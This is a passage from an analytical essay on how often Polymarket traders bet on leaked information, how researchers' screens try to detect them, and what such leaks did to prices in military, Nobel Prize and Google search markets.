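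If the rules for spotting insiders miss two out of three markets that have them, the share of markets with insiders rises to 18% and the improvement to about 14%. Broader screens for suspicious trades flag far more accounts, but most of those may be innocent. The assumption about price moves is probably too generous, because Gómez-Cram and colleagues found no significant improvement when suspected insiders traded more.

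On this evidence, leaks account for a few percent of Polymarket's accuracy, and it is hard to justify an estimate much above 15% without assuming that many of the skilled accounts are trading on leaks. The calculation also leaves out any research that outsiders gave up for fear of insiders, and counting that loss would make the net contribution of leaks even smaller.

However, an average over 210,322 markets is a poor guide to any one of them. Most are about sport, cryptocurrency and elections, where a leak rarely settles the question. In a market on a secret that a few dozen people know, the crowd may have no evidence and the skilled accounts may have no data to analyse, so one leaked fact could account for nearly all of the price's accuracy.

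## How much trading uses leaked information, and how can anyone tell?

The estimate that leaks account for a few percent of Polymarket's accuracy depends on how many markets have insiders. Nobody can count insiders directly, because the public ledger records every trade but not what the trader knew. Researchers instead use screens, which are rules for flagging trades that look like an insider's. Their results range from 152 suspicious wallets (blockchain accounts) to more than 200,000 suspicious positions, largely because the screens measure different things.

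### Scoring each wallet in each market

The largest count comes from two law professors, Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*. They screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. An insider may know about one event and nothing else, so they scored each pairing of a wallet with a market. Someone who has bet on 40 football matches and one product launch gets 41 scores. A pair scores higher if:

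- the bet was large compared with other people's bets;
- it was large compared with the wallet's own usual bets;
- it made money;
- the wallet placed it shortly before the event;
- the wallet bet mostly on one side.

The woman who bought 6,000 Costco contracts would score high on most of these measures. She bought far more than anyone else, bought only Yes, and more than doubled her money, though she would have scored higher on timing if she had waited until the night before.

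The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, with a total profit of $143 million and a win rate of 69.9%. In March 2026 Mitts and Ofir called the $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen excluded positions under $500, covered only purchases, and missed insiders who kept their bets small. But if many of the flagged traders had no inside information, the total could just as easily be far too high.

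### Why a 69.9% win rate proves little

A win rate means little without the price the trader paid. Suppose someone with no special knowledge buys 100 contracts in each of 100 markets at 75 cents, and 75 cents is a fair price. She spends $7,500, wins 75 times on average and gets $7,500 back. Her win rate is higher than 69.9%, but she has made no profit. A trader who buys at 10 cents and wins only 30% of the time triples his money.

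A later version of the study compares the outcome of each bet with its price. Macey and Enriques report that it covers 197,705 flagged pairs in resolved markets. Of these, 75.03% finished on the winning side, compared with the 74.35% implied by the prices paid, a difference of roughly 1,350 winners. The 69.9% figure is the share of pairs that made money. It differs because a trader can finish on the winning side and still lose money, for instance by selling most of her contracts cheaply during a scare.

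Selection also raises the win rate, because profit is one of the five signals. Suppose 1,000 people with no inside information bet at 50 cents and 500 of them win. A screen that flags 60% of the winners and 30% of the losers will flag 450 people, of whom 300, or 67%, won.

Mitts and Ofir also ran a permutation test, which reshuffles data many times to see what chance alone would produce, and found that the 69.9% win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the chance result. That number is so high largely because the sample is large. With 200,000 coin tosses, one standard deviation of the win rate is about 0.11 percentage points, so 60 of them come to about 7 points. The test makes pure luck a poor explanation for the group's results as a whole, but it can't distinguish between leaks, good research and the screen's bias toward selecting winners.

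The flagged pairs made about $119 million more than their prices implied. Pairs in the two highest bands of the score made $171.8 million more, and pairs in the two lower bands made $52.8 million less. Since there were so few extra winners, the biggest bets must have done much better than the rest. If the pool contains many insiders, they are probably in the higher bands, and the lower bands as a group show no sign of an advantage.

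Still, a score that rises with profit will put big winners in the top bands whatever the reason they won. The French trader who bet on Trump in 2024 made about $85 million on large, one-sided bets. If the screen flagged his accounts, his profit could make up more than half of the $143 million, even though nobody could have leaked the November result in October.

Mitts's definition of "informed" trading covers more than leaks. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he counts the county-by-county election models that some traders built as non-public information, because others didn't have them. He also describes the analysis as "just a statistical screen". He and Ofir have withdrawn the lower-bound claim and no longer present the $143 million as a measure of insider profit.

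### Longshot bets that win too often

A simpler approach is to look only at cheap contracts, where a high win rate is harder to explain. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every Polymarket market that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It counts a longshot bet when one wallet spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. There were 66,425 such bets, from 10,944 wallets.

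| Type of market | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What a politician will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

If prices are right, any group of bets bought at 35 cents or less should win at most 35% of the time. The military figure is at least 17 points above that limit. It is also better evidence than the 69.9%, because its definition limits the price and doesn't require the bet to have won.

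The main weakness is that many of the bets depend on the same event, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. When an air strike happens, the contracts for a strike by Saturday, by Sunday and by the end of the month can all pay out, and everyone who bought them cheaply wins together. The Collective similarly points out that prices understated Trump's chances in 2024, so many longshot bets won without inside information. A few military surprises in 2025 and 2026 could have had the same effect, so the number of surprises matters more than the number of bets.

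Some winners may also have learned of an event from someone else. The Collective notes that automated traders watch the ledger for bets that look like an insider's and copy them. One leak can therefore produce a dozen winning longshot bets, only one of them placed by someone who had the leaked information.

The timing of winning bets also suggests that some people knew the dates of military operations. In the last 12 hours before military markets resolved, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods, while winning bets on elections were spread more evenly over the final days. But the Collective counted back from resolution, which comes after the event, so a few of the late winners may have bet on the first reports before the price adjusted.

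Someone who secretly knows the date of an event can also make more money on a contract that covers fewer days. In 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, Yes cost an average of 10 cents when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it allowed more than a week. A winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 at 10 cents and $1,325 at 43 cents. Insiders who know a date therefore have good reason to make longshot bets. But a screen for longshot bets will miss an official who has heard that a strike is off, since she would buy No at a high price.

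### How many perfect records would luck produce?

The Collective also measured the share of wallets that won at least 90% of their longshot bets, sorting political markets by who decides the outcome. The share was 11% where large populations decide, as in elections and approval ratings, 14% where the outcome depends on one politician's personal behaviour, and 18% where a group such as a military command or a central bank decides.

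Hardly anyone can have inside knowledge of how millions of people will vote, so the 11% is a rough measure of what luck and judgement produce. If luck and judgement would also give 11% of wallets near-perfect records in the group-decided markets, they would account for about six in ten of the suspicious wallets there. Leaks might explain the other four in ten. The comparison is rough because a perfect record is easier to keep over fewer bets.

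In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to narrow down the suspects. Its paper, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, draws on 78,496 longshot bets from 12,355 wallets. The group picked out wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. It found 152 such wallets in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million.

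These wallets have high win rates because the definition requires it. How surprising that is depends on how many bets each wallet made. At a fair price of 25 cents, the chance of winning at least three quarters of them by luck is:

| Longshot bets by one wallet | Chance of qualifying by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.4% |

So if 600 wallets each made a single bet at 25 cents, about 150 would qualify by luck alone, each with a 100% win rate. It would take about 36,000 wallets with eight such bets each to produce the same number of qualifying wallets by luck.

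The wallets' average return of 132%, compared with small losses for high-volume traders and bots, has the same problem, since any group chosen for winning will show a good return. Two other findings are less circular because neither was part of the definition. More than half of the 152 wallets made their first longshot bet within two days of joining Polymarket, and they were more likely than other longshot bettors to convert their winnings to ordinary money. However, new wallets have usually made few bets, and wallets with few bets are the most likely to reach 75% by luck.

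A cleaner test would count the losers among all the new, specialised wallets that made large longshot bets on military events. At a price of 25 cents, luck would produce about 450 losers alongside the 152 winners, so a count of only 50 losers would mean that many of the winners knew something. The 52% win rate across all military longshots suggests too few losers for luck alone, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the bets were on the same events.

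### Scoring the price instead of the trader

Maksym Nechepurenko, who also compared the Polymarket studies, takes a different approach. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a leakage score, the share of a contract's total price move that came before the news:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

If the Costco contract opened at 30 cents, stood at 45 just before the company's announcement and then paid $1, its score is 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.21. A score of 0 means the price had not moved before the news, and 1 means it had already reached the final payout. The score is negative if the price had moved in the wrong direction.

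This measure is close to the one in the newswire study, which could compare hacked quarters with unhacked ones. A single event contract has no such comparison, so a price that rose because of good public analysis gets the same score as one that rose because of a stolen memo.

The score can also be high for trivial reasons. A contract that opens at 94 cents, rises to 99.6 and then pays $1 scores 0.93, although the price rose less than 6 cents and traders expected the result from the start. Nechepurenko therefore uses only contracts that open between 10 and 90 cents.

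The harder problem is deciding when the news came out. Nechepurenko scored one contract, on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026, using two different times. The score was +0.11 using the first news reports of an entry, but −0.33 using the hour before the contract resolved. The negative score would mean the price had moved away from the truth.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, then tried the method on 12,708 markets of the kinds where insiders are most likely. It scored 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores held steady when he shifted the assumed time of the news. He also tried 32 markets from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected informed trading. Only one could be scored, on whether US regulators would approve Bitcoin funds, and its score of 0.012 means that almost none of the price move came before the news.

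Vague contracts caused many of the failures. In 14 of the 32 markets, the question depended on a word such as "strike" or "custody" that didn't identify one clear event. When Nechepurenko had a sample of event dates checked a second time, the two dates matched to the day only 57.8% of the time.

Where Nechepurenko could compute scores, the typical one was negative in every group of markets, because the price of a contract with a deadline normally falls as time passes without the event. Suppose a contract on an event within 30 days opens at 50 cents and falls to 5 cents after 25 days with no event. An insider then buys on a leak, the price doubles to 10 cents, and the event happens the next day. The score is (0.10 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = −0.8, despite the insider's trade. When he corrected for the normal decline, the typical score for recent markets on formal regulatory decisions rose from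 −0.21 to −0.02. The score for military and corporate markets rose from −0.55 to −0.34, and the score for markets on regulatory announcements stayed at about −0.8.

The method produced reliable scores for only 12 of 12,708 markets, too few to estimate how common leaks are. It may still be useful for a single contract with clear wording and a well-documented event.

### Why a good screen flags mostly honest people

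Even an excellent screen can be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Imagine one that catches 80% of the bets that use leaked information and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Its usefulness depends on how common leaks are among the bets it examines. For every 100,000 bets:

| Bets that use a leak | Leaked bets flagged | Honest bets flagged | Share of flagged bets that used a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
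| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 950 | 81% |

In the top row, 93% of the suspects are innocent because the rule wrongly flags some honest bettors, and they far outnumber those using leaked information. For the same reason, a screen of everything on Polymarket will produce a long list of suspects, whoever runs it. The rule gives much better results where leaks are common, so it makes sense to screen military markets separately from football.

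Real screens have unknown error rates because researchers have very few confirmed insiders to test them on. Nechepurenko puts the number of high-confidence cases over two years at 10 to 30. In one encouraging case, Gómez-Cram and colleagues' April rule, which looked for new accounts that bet on one event and then stopped, flagged three accounts that had bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. Nechepurenko points out that the leading account's profit matches, to the dollar, the figure in the indictment of an American soldier. The rule seems to have caught at least one person whom prosecutors consider an insider, but this is very weak evidence about the other 1,900 or so accounts on its list.

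Nechepurenko suggests that some of those could be accounts opened to collect a promotional reward, or bots built for one event and then switched off.

### From an anomaly to proof

Even when a screen correctly identifies an insider, her trades don't establish that she broke any rule. Macey and Enriques note that the ledger doesn't show who owns the wallet, where the information came from, or whether trading on it breached a duty. A campaign aide who bets on a confidential poll could place the same bets as a trader who paid for his own poll, but only the aide would be breaching a duty.

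It can be hard to find out who owns a wallet. Mitts said in the Columbia Law School interview that the soldier was easy to trace because he had used a personal email address, but that his case was an exception. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to trace the money behind its 152 wallets, but much of it had passed through shared wallets that pool many users' funds. Tracing it further would require a subpoena, because Polymarket's offshore exchange doesn't require customers to identify themselves.

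More data can also weaken a suspicion of insider trading. In November 2026 the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, checked the trader's other bets on the ledger and found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations. A large winning bet can look much less strange beside the same person's other bets, so they are worth checking before publishing an accusation.

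### What the estimates agree on

Trading on leaks is a small part of Polymarket by every available measure. The 152 military wallets won about $8 million, and Gómez-Cram and colleagues found 967 likely insider accounts that made up 0.2% of volume. Mitts and Ofir found $119 million in excess profit. Surely not all of it came from leaks, but even the full amount is less than 1% of the $13.76 billion that traders exchanged from 2023 to 2025.

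The screens miss people, and experience with stock trading suggests they could miss many. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that insiders trade ahead of one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, at least four times the rate at which anyone is prosecuted. They expect less insider trading in prediction markets, because a company's finance staff see valuable secrets every quarter, while a television producer who knows how a series ends has one secret to trade on, in a thin market, and would risk her career by using it. Mitts and Ofir reply that the true number of insiders could be higher than a low count suggests, since methods that study track records tend to miss people with only one secret.

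Both can be right. There could be several times as many insiders as the screens find, and they could still account for a small share of trading, because sport and elections make up so much of the total.

Across the evidence, suspicious results cluster in markets whose outcomes a small group decides in private, especially military ones, and in a small number of large bets. If the 52% win rate even partly reflects leaks, there is a fair chance that someone trading a contract on a military strike has seen the plan. There is much less reason to suspect this kind of leak in markets on football matches or national elections.

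## What did bets on secret military operations do to prices?

Military markets are the most likely place to find traders who have seen the plan, so they are a good place to check how such traders affect prices. The best-documented cases are the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, and the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In all three, traders with suspiciously good timing made large profits, yet shortly before the news, prices still implied that the events were unlikely.

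### The capture of Maduro

US forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas before dawn on January 3, 2026. In the four days before the raid, a new Polymarket account called Burdensome-Mix bought hundreds of thousands of Yes contracts on "Maduro out by January 31, 2026?". In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, alleging that the account was his and that he had helped plan the raid. He has pleaded not guilty.

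According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke worked on the operation from about December 8, 2025, and had promised in writing never to reveal classified information. He allegedly opened the account on December 26. Michael Lowe, a Dallas defence lawyer, reviews the court documents in *Polymarket Insider Trading and Federal Wire Fraud* and writes that Van Dyke first tried a CFTC-regulated exchange, almost certainly Kalshi. It turned him down, and he contacted customer support three days in a row to get the decision reversed. He then allegedly went to Polymarket's offshore exchange, which doesn't check customers' identities.

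| When the account bought | Yes contracts on "Maduro out" |
|---|---|
| December 30, evening | 14,600 |
| January 1, evening | 73,700 |
| January 2, morning | 90,300 |
| January 2, 8:30 to 10 p.m. | more than 250,000 |

In total it bought about 436,000 contracts for $32,538, or 7.5 cents each. At 4:21 a.m. Eastern Time on January 3, President Trump announced that the operation had succeeded, and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents. Polymarket resolved the contract to Yes at 7:14.

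Published figures for the profit on the Burdensome-Mix account differ. Mitts and Ofir wrote in March that it had made about $485,000 from a stake of $38,500. Prosecutors put Van Dyke's profit from the account at $409,881, and the CFTC put it at just over $404,000. The CFTC counted only the "Maduro out" contract, while prosecutors also counted smaller bets on whether US forces would enter Venezuela, whether the US would invade, and whether Trump would invoke war powers. Those bets cost about $1,400 and added about $6,000 to the profit.

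The Justice Department's release gives the stake as $33,034 and the date of the last bet as January 26, which look like typing errors. The indictment gives $33,934 and January 2, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), and by January 26 Maduro had been in American custody for three weeks. Mitts and Ofir published their higher figure before the indictment, and the prosecutors' figure is probably more accurate because they could look at the soldier's bank and exchange accounts. By either figure, the account made about $12 for every dollar staked.

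### Why the price hardly moved

In the Costco example, an order for 6,000 contracts used up every offer from 31 to 36 cents. Burdensome-Mix bought more than 70 times as many and still paid only 7.5 cents on average. Even if its first 178,600 contracts had been free, the other 257,400 would have averaged 12.6 cents each. If the first ones cost a more realistic 6 cents, the rest averaged 8.5 cents. The very last contracts may have cost more, but the price that evening would have implied roughly a one-in-ten chance that Maduro would be gone within four weeks.

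One reason is that many people were willing to sell. Someone who sells Yes at 7.5 cents is in effect buying No at 92.5, and earns 8% in a month if nothing happens. Presidents rarely lose power in any given month, so this looks like a safe profit, and patient traders routinely sell longshots this way. Together, the people on the other side of these trades put up about $403,000 against the account's $32,538. When such sellers have offers near the current price, a buyer can take many contracts without paying much more.

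The orders also looked ordinary. The three purchases on the last evening cost at most about $11,000 each, and tension between Washington and Caracas was public knowledge. A market maker had no good way to distinguish an informed soldier from someone guessing from the news, just as the market maker in Kyle's model can't separate the insider's orders from those of uninformed traders.

If the allegations are true, the trader was also trying not to be noticed, at least by the end. The account was new, so it had no winning record to attract followers. The trader started small and bought more than half the position on the last evening, when others had little time to react. On January 6, Van Dyke allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

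Trading volume revealed more than the price did. In January, a group of senators wrote to the head of the CFTC about the "improbable increase in trades" that the Wall Street Journal had found in the hours before the capture (Office of Senator Schiff, *Letter to CFTC Chair Selig Suspicious Polymarket Trade*, 2026).

The price reached 37.5 cents before Trump's announcement, but first reports from Caracas are a likelier cause of that rise than the account's purchases. The account had finished buying by 10 p.m., and the raid took place in the six hours between then and the announcement. Other traders who had spotted the account may also have contributed. The official announcement then raised the price more in four minutes than all the earlier buying had.

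### The trial

Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, and opening statements followed the next day. ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the prosecutor's claim that Van Dyke "breached the trust the Army placed in him so he could make money". His lawyer, Mark Geragos, told the jury that Van Dyke had used no secret information and had placed the bets before anyone ordered Maduro's capture.

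Uncertainty about whether a plan would go ahead might matter less to a trader than to a jury. Someone who knew of a plan and thought it had a one-in-three chance of going ahead in January could buy at 7.5 cents and expect to get back more than four times his stake. But the uncertainty does matter for judging the price. If even the planners were unsure, the price in a perfectly informed market would have been closer to 33 cents than to $1 on January 2, so the missing information would have raised the price by about 25 cents.

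Three of the five charges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, and depend on whether the bets were "swaps". The law's definition includes contracts on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Prosecutors argue American military action against Venezuela is such an event, and the defence argues these were simply bets. Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the case and left the question for the trial, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). The fourth charge, wire fraud, doesn't depend on whether the bets were swaps and carries the longest maximum sentence, 20 years. It rests on the theory that a person who trades on a secret defrauds whoever entrusted him with it. The fifth concerns what Van Dyke did with the money, including a transfer of $300,000 to his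 bank.

The CFTC is suing Van Dyke separately. According to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*, this is the agency's first insider trading case over event contracts and its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule". Congress passed that rule, nicknamed after the star of *Trading Places*, in 2010 to target the misuse of government information.

### The strike on Iran

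In the hours before the February 28 strike, six new wallets bought Yes on "US strikes Iran by February 28?" at prices as low as 10 cents. Together they made about $1.2 million, according to Mitts and Ofir. One, called Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000.

The same contract had traded at a similar price, 20 cents, a week earlier, when its deadline was a week further away. A 20% chance spread evenly over the week from February 21 is about 3% a day, so with one day left and no new information, the contract should have traded at about 3 cents. At 17 cents, traders thought a strike that day was more than five times as likely as the earlier price had implied.

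Leaks may not have contributed to the price rise. Governments find it hard to hide the approach of a war, and people who follow troop movements and embassy notices could have pushed the price up without any secret information. Even a week earlier, traders had thought a strike likely at some point in the year. So Iran's government didn't need Polymarket to know that an attack might be coming, but it didn't know the date.

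The six wallets had enough money to move the price. If they paid between 10 and 17 cents per contract and held to the end, their $1.2 million profit implies they bought about 1.4 million contracts for $130,000 to $250,000, several times what Burdensome-Mix spent. The price was still only 17 cents 71 minutes before the news, so either they did much of their buying after that or, as in the Maduro market, sellers met their demand without the price rising much.

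The case against the owners of these wallets is weaker than the one against Van Dyke. Quartz (2026) reports that a blockchain analytics firm identified them as suspected insiders, but the firm did so after the strike. A fair test would also count the new wallets that bought Yes on earlier deadlines and lost everything. Mitts and Ofir didn't know who owned the six wallets and suggested that the owners might be foreign nationals. The case against Van Dyke was the first of its kind in the United States, which means that federal prosecutors had not charged anyone over the Iran bets by late April.

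### Israel and the June 2025 war

Israel had a similar case before Van Dyke's. By March 2026, Israeli authorities had indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir see the Israeli case as close to the theory they want American regulators to adopt, under which a soldier who bets on secret plans breaches a duty to the state. Unlike Van Dyke's case, it has two defendants, one of them a civilian. Prediction markets can attract people to secrets they would otherwise have no use for.

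The American part of the same war offers better evidence of whether bets moved a price, which an indictment doesn't show. In June 2025, US aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities after a deception that included decoy bombers. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found 19 longshot bets on Polymarket contracts that named the day, placed in the hours before the strike and worth $164,292 in total. Eight wallets made a combined $1.8 million, and one made nearly $500,000.

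If those 19 bets produced the whole profit, the buyers paid about 8 cents a contract on average. Even as $164,292 came in within hours, the market priced a strike that day as unlikely, at least while these buyers were still buying. The Collective argues that the deception left no public sign of the timing, which makes luck and clever analysis less convincing explanations than they were in February 2026. But the Collective chose this example because the winners stood out.

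### Copying the insider

Outsiders can also learn from an insider by watching accounts on Polymarket's public ledger, without waiting for the price to change. A program can read each new trade and check how old the account is, how much it spent and whether it has bet on anything else. If the bet looks suspicious, the program buys the same contract.

Copying can make a market respond faster, but how far the price should move depends on how often such accounts belong to insiders. Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents, which is fair given the public news, and a day-old account spends $10,000 on Yes. Let *q* be the chance that its owner is an insider who is always right. If the owner is not an insider, the chance of the event is still 10%, so the new fair price is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.10.

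| Share of such accounts that belong to insiders | Fair price after the bet |
|---|---|
| None | 10 cents |
| 1 in 18 | 15 cents |
| 1 in 3 | 40 cents |
| 1 in 2 | 55 cents |

Someone who copies the bet at 15 cents makes money on average if more than 1 in 18 of these accounts are genuine. Copying can therefore be profitable even if most of the accounts aren't genuine, and as long as copiers judge the odds correctly, their trades make the price more accurate.

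Copiers can make the price less accurate by moving it too far. If they push it to 40 cents when only 1 in 18 suspicious accounts belongs to an insider, the average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.13 if everyone had ignored the suspicious account and left the price at 10 cents. After a year of headlines about soldiers and mysterious wallets, people may well overestimate how many big bettors have inside information.

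Copiers are also easy to trick. Someone with no information could open a new account, buy 20,000 contracts at 10 cents in one conspicuous order, wait for copiers to push the price to 20 cents, and sell to them at around 18. That would turn $2,000 into $3,600, and the price would have moved without any new information. The more people trust such orders as a signal, the more profitable the trick becomes.

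The evidence that large traders copy suspected insiders comes mainly from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. It considers 152 specialised wallets the likeliest insiders, and found that high-volume traders and semi-automated bots took the same positions after those wallets did, around the June 2025 and February 2026 strikes on Iran. This order is consistent with copying, but the later traders could also have been slower to react to the same news. The Collective looked only at wallets with winning records and at two strikes that happened, so its data can't show how often copying spreads a false alarm. High-volume traders and bots also lose a little on average, which doesn't suggest that they have found an easy way to profit from other people's secrets.

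Copying also changes how an insider behaves. If bots copy her first purchase and push up the price, she pays more for the rest. She can avoid this by spreading her purchases across several new accounts or by buying everything at the last moment. Buying late leaves less time for anyone to use the price.

### Reading the price in Caracas or Tehran

In their letter, the senators warned that foreign adversaries could use contracts on military operations to their advantage, InGame reported. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, argues that if traders can see and respond to insiders' bets in real time, so can intelligence agencies around the world. High-volume traders who join in afterwards make the leak even more visible.

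Market prices could help an adversary decide whether to put its air defences on alert. Suppose an attack on unprepared defences does avoidable damage worth 20 times the expense of a night on alert. An alert is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack that night is above 5%. By this test, the Maduro price was useless to Venezuela. A 10% chance that Maduro would be gone within four weeks is less than half a percent a night, and that includes every way he might have lost power. The Iran contracts implied an 8% chance of an attack on a single day in June 2025 and a 17% chance on a single day in February 2026, and either would have justified an alert. However, Iran already had other reasons to be on alert by then, and 71 minutes was not long to respond.

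An adversary could do better by watching individual accounts than by watching prices. About half of the large longshot bets on military markets win, so an intelligence officer who treated each one as a warning might have been right about half the time. That win rate has weaknesses, but it is probably the best evidence for the security objection. On the evening of January 2, such an officer could have seen a week-old account spend about $20,000 betting on Maduro's fall, a few hours before the helicopters arrived.

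There is no public evidence that any government has acted on a Polymarket price or a suspicious wallet. The raid on Caracas and both strikes on Iran went ahead, and the raid succeeded even though the account did most of its buying that same evening. That is somewhat reassuring, but a government that avoided an attack because of a bet would probably not announce it. An agency that relied on such warnings would be easy to mislead. Anyone planning an operation could buy a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts on the wrong date, which would cost far less than decoy bombers. If governments began placing such bets, prices on military markets would become less accurate for everyone else.

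Air-defence commanders and families living near a target can see the same market price, so a price that warns the families also warns the commanders. If leaks had moved the February contract to 80 cents one day early, the market would have given a much better forecast and done much more damage to the operation. In these cases the market gave little warning and did little damage, mostly because the people with information bought late and there were many sellers.

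Defenders of these markets reply that the blame lies with whoever broke a promise of secrecy, because a price can reveal only what someone has already leaked. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said when announcing the charges against Van Dyke that laws protecting national security information fully apply to prediction markets. The market may even help catch the leaker. Burdensome-Mix's trades were public, unlike a private conversation with a foreign diplomat, and Polymarket itself reported the account to the authorities.

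The reply works if the secret would have got out anyway. Nobody has suggested that Van Dyke was passing plans to anyone. His lawyer argued that he never disclosed details of the operation and so kept to his nondisclosure agreements, though Judge Garnett ruled that the defence could not present this to the jury as an answer to the insider trading charges. If the prosecutors are right, the market let a soldier who had kept secrets for 17 years make $400,000 from one without telling anyone, and the bet was the only disclosure. He was also caught too late to protect the raid, as prosecutors unsealed the indictment 110 days after US forces had flown Maduro out of Venezuela.

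## What did leaks do to prices on low-stakes events?

Other suspected leaks concern a peace prize, a list of popular searches and a pop star's engagement. No military operation depends on these outcomes, and few people need to know them early. They are therefore good cases for asking how much a more accurate price is worth shortly before the official announcement.

### The Nobel Peace Prize

The five members of the Norwegian Nobel Committee chose the 2025 Peace Prize winner on Monday, October 6, according to local media reports cited in Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). At 11 a.m. that Friday in Oslo, they announced the winner, María Corina Machado, a Venezuelan opposition leader whom no expert or news outlet had named among the favourites.

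Late on Thursday, Polymarket put María Corina Machado's chance of winning the Nobel Peace Prize below 4%. Her price began to climb shortly after midnight in Oslo. Jindra and Golemac (2026) report in *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?* that it rose from 3.6 cents to more than 70 in 90 minutes. New Business Age's *Nobel Institute Confirms Leak of Peace Prize Winner* reports a rise from 3.75 to nearly 73 cents in less than two hours. Either way, the jump ended about nine hours before the announcement.

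One bet seems to have started the price rise. Kristian Berg Harpviken, the director of the Norwegian Nobel Institute, said that others followed the first bet and that the total wagered quickly reached $2.2 million, according to Shepparton News. The followers were guessing that the first buyer knew something, and the price reflected their confidence. If 4 cents was a fair price before the bet, 72 cents was fair afterwards only if there was about a 71% chance that the first buyer knew the answer.

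The Institute opened an inquiry that day, and within three days Norwegian officials considered cyber espionage the most likely cause. At the end of January 2026 the Institute confirmed that somebody had "illegally" leaked the name, and MercoPress' *Betting spike ahead of Machado's Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) reports that the Institute still thought a cyberattack "most likely". One of Norway's intelligence agencies took part in the investigation, but investigators could not establish who was responsible, whether it was a criminal or a state, or whether they wanted to make money or damage the prize's credibility.

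If the Institute is right, this is a rare prediction market case of hacked rather than leaked information. The thieves who sold company press releases also gave traders a few hours' head start, and share prices reflected about 15% of the news before publication. Machado's price moved about 70% of the way from 4 cents to $1 before the announcement. The comparison makes the prediction market look better than it should, because the 15% is an average over thousands of announcements, while the Nobel case became famous because the jump was so large.

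The trades had one clear benefit. Macey and Enriques, citing Mitts and Ofir, note that the betting was the sign that someone had obtained the committee's decision, and that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### How much more accurate was the price?

In the last minutes before the announcement, the leak cut the price's squared error by 90%, from the 0.92 it would have been at 4 cents to 0.09 at 70 cents.

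But people can read a price for as long as the market is open. Suppose a contract trades at 4 cents for 30 days, apart from a jump to 70 cents at some point before the event happens. Its average error depends mostly on how long the higher price lasts:

| When the price jumps to 70 cents | Average squared error over 30 days | Squared error at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.922 | 0.92 |
| 90 minutes before the announcement | 0.920 | 0.09 |
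| 9 hours before, roughly as in the Nobel market | 0.911 | 0.09 |
| 4 days before, when the committee decided | 0.811 | 0.09 |

Ninety minutes is 1/480 of 30 days, so the average falls by only 1/480 of the difference between 0.92 and 0.09. The nine hours in the Nobel case lowered the average by about 1%.

Even a leak on the Monday would have cut the average by only 12%. Before then the committee had made no decision that could leak, and a price of 4 cents may have been a good forecast, because the committee might have chosen somebody else.

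The measured effect of leaks therefore depends on when prices are scored. The Nobel leak removed nearly all the error in prices an hour before the announcement, but it had no effect on prices a day before, which is when some of the studies of central bank decisions and company earnings score them. The earlier estimate that leaks account for a few percent of Polymarket's accuracy assumed that the insiders had already traded. If they all traded as late as the Nobel buyers, and contracts were open for 30 days, the average gain over the contracts' lives would be less than 0.1%.

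Averaging over time gives a quiet night in September the same weight as the eve of the announcement, when far more people are probably looking at the price. The average would be a better guide if it weighted each hour by the number of people who used the price. Nobody collects that figure, but we can consider who those people might be.

### Google's Year in Search

Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, its rankings of the year's notable searches. In 2025, Polymarket offered contracts on who would top the list of people. InGame reported on the day Google published the results that an account called AlphaRaccoon had won 22 of its 23 bets on them.

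On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Google's results between October 15 and December 4 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly found the answers in an internal tool that displayed "Google Confidential" in red.

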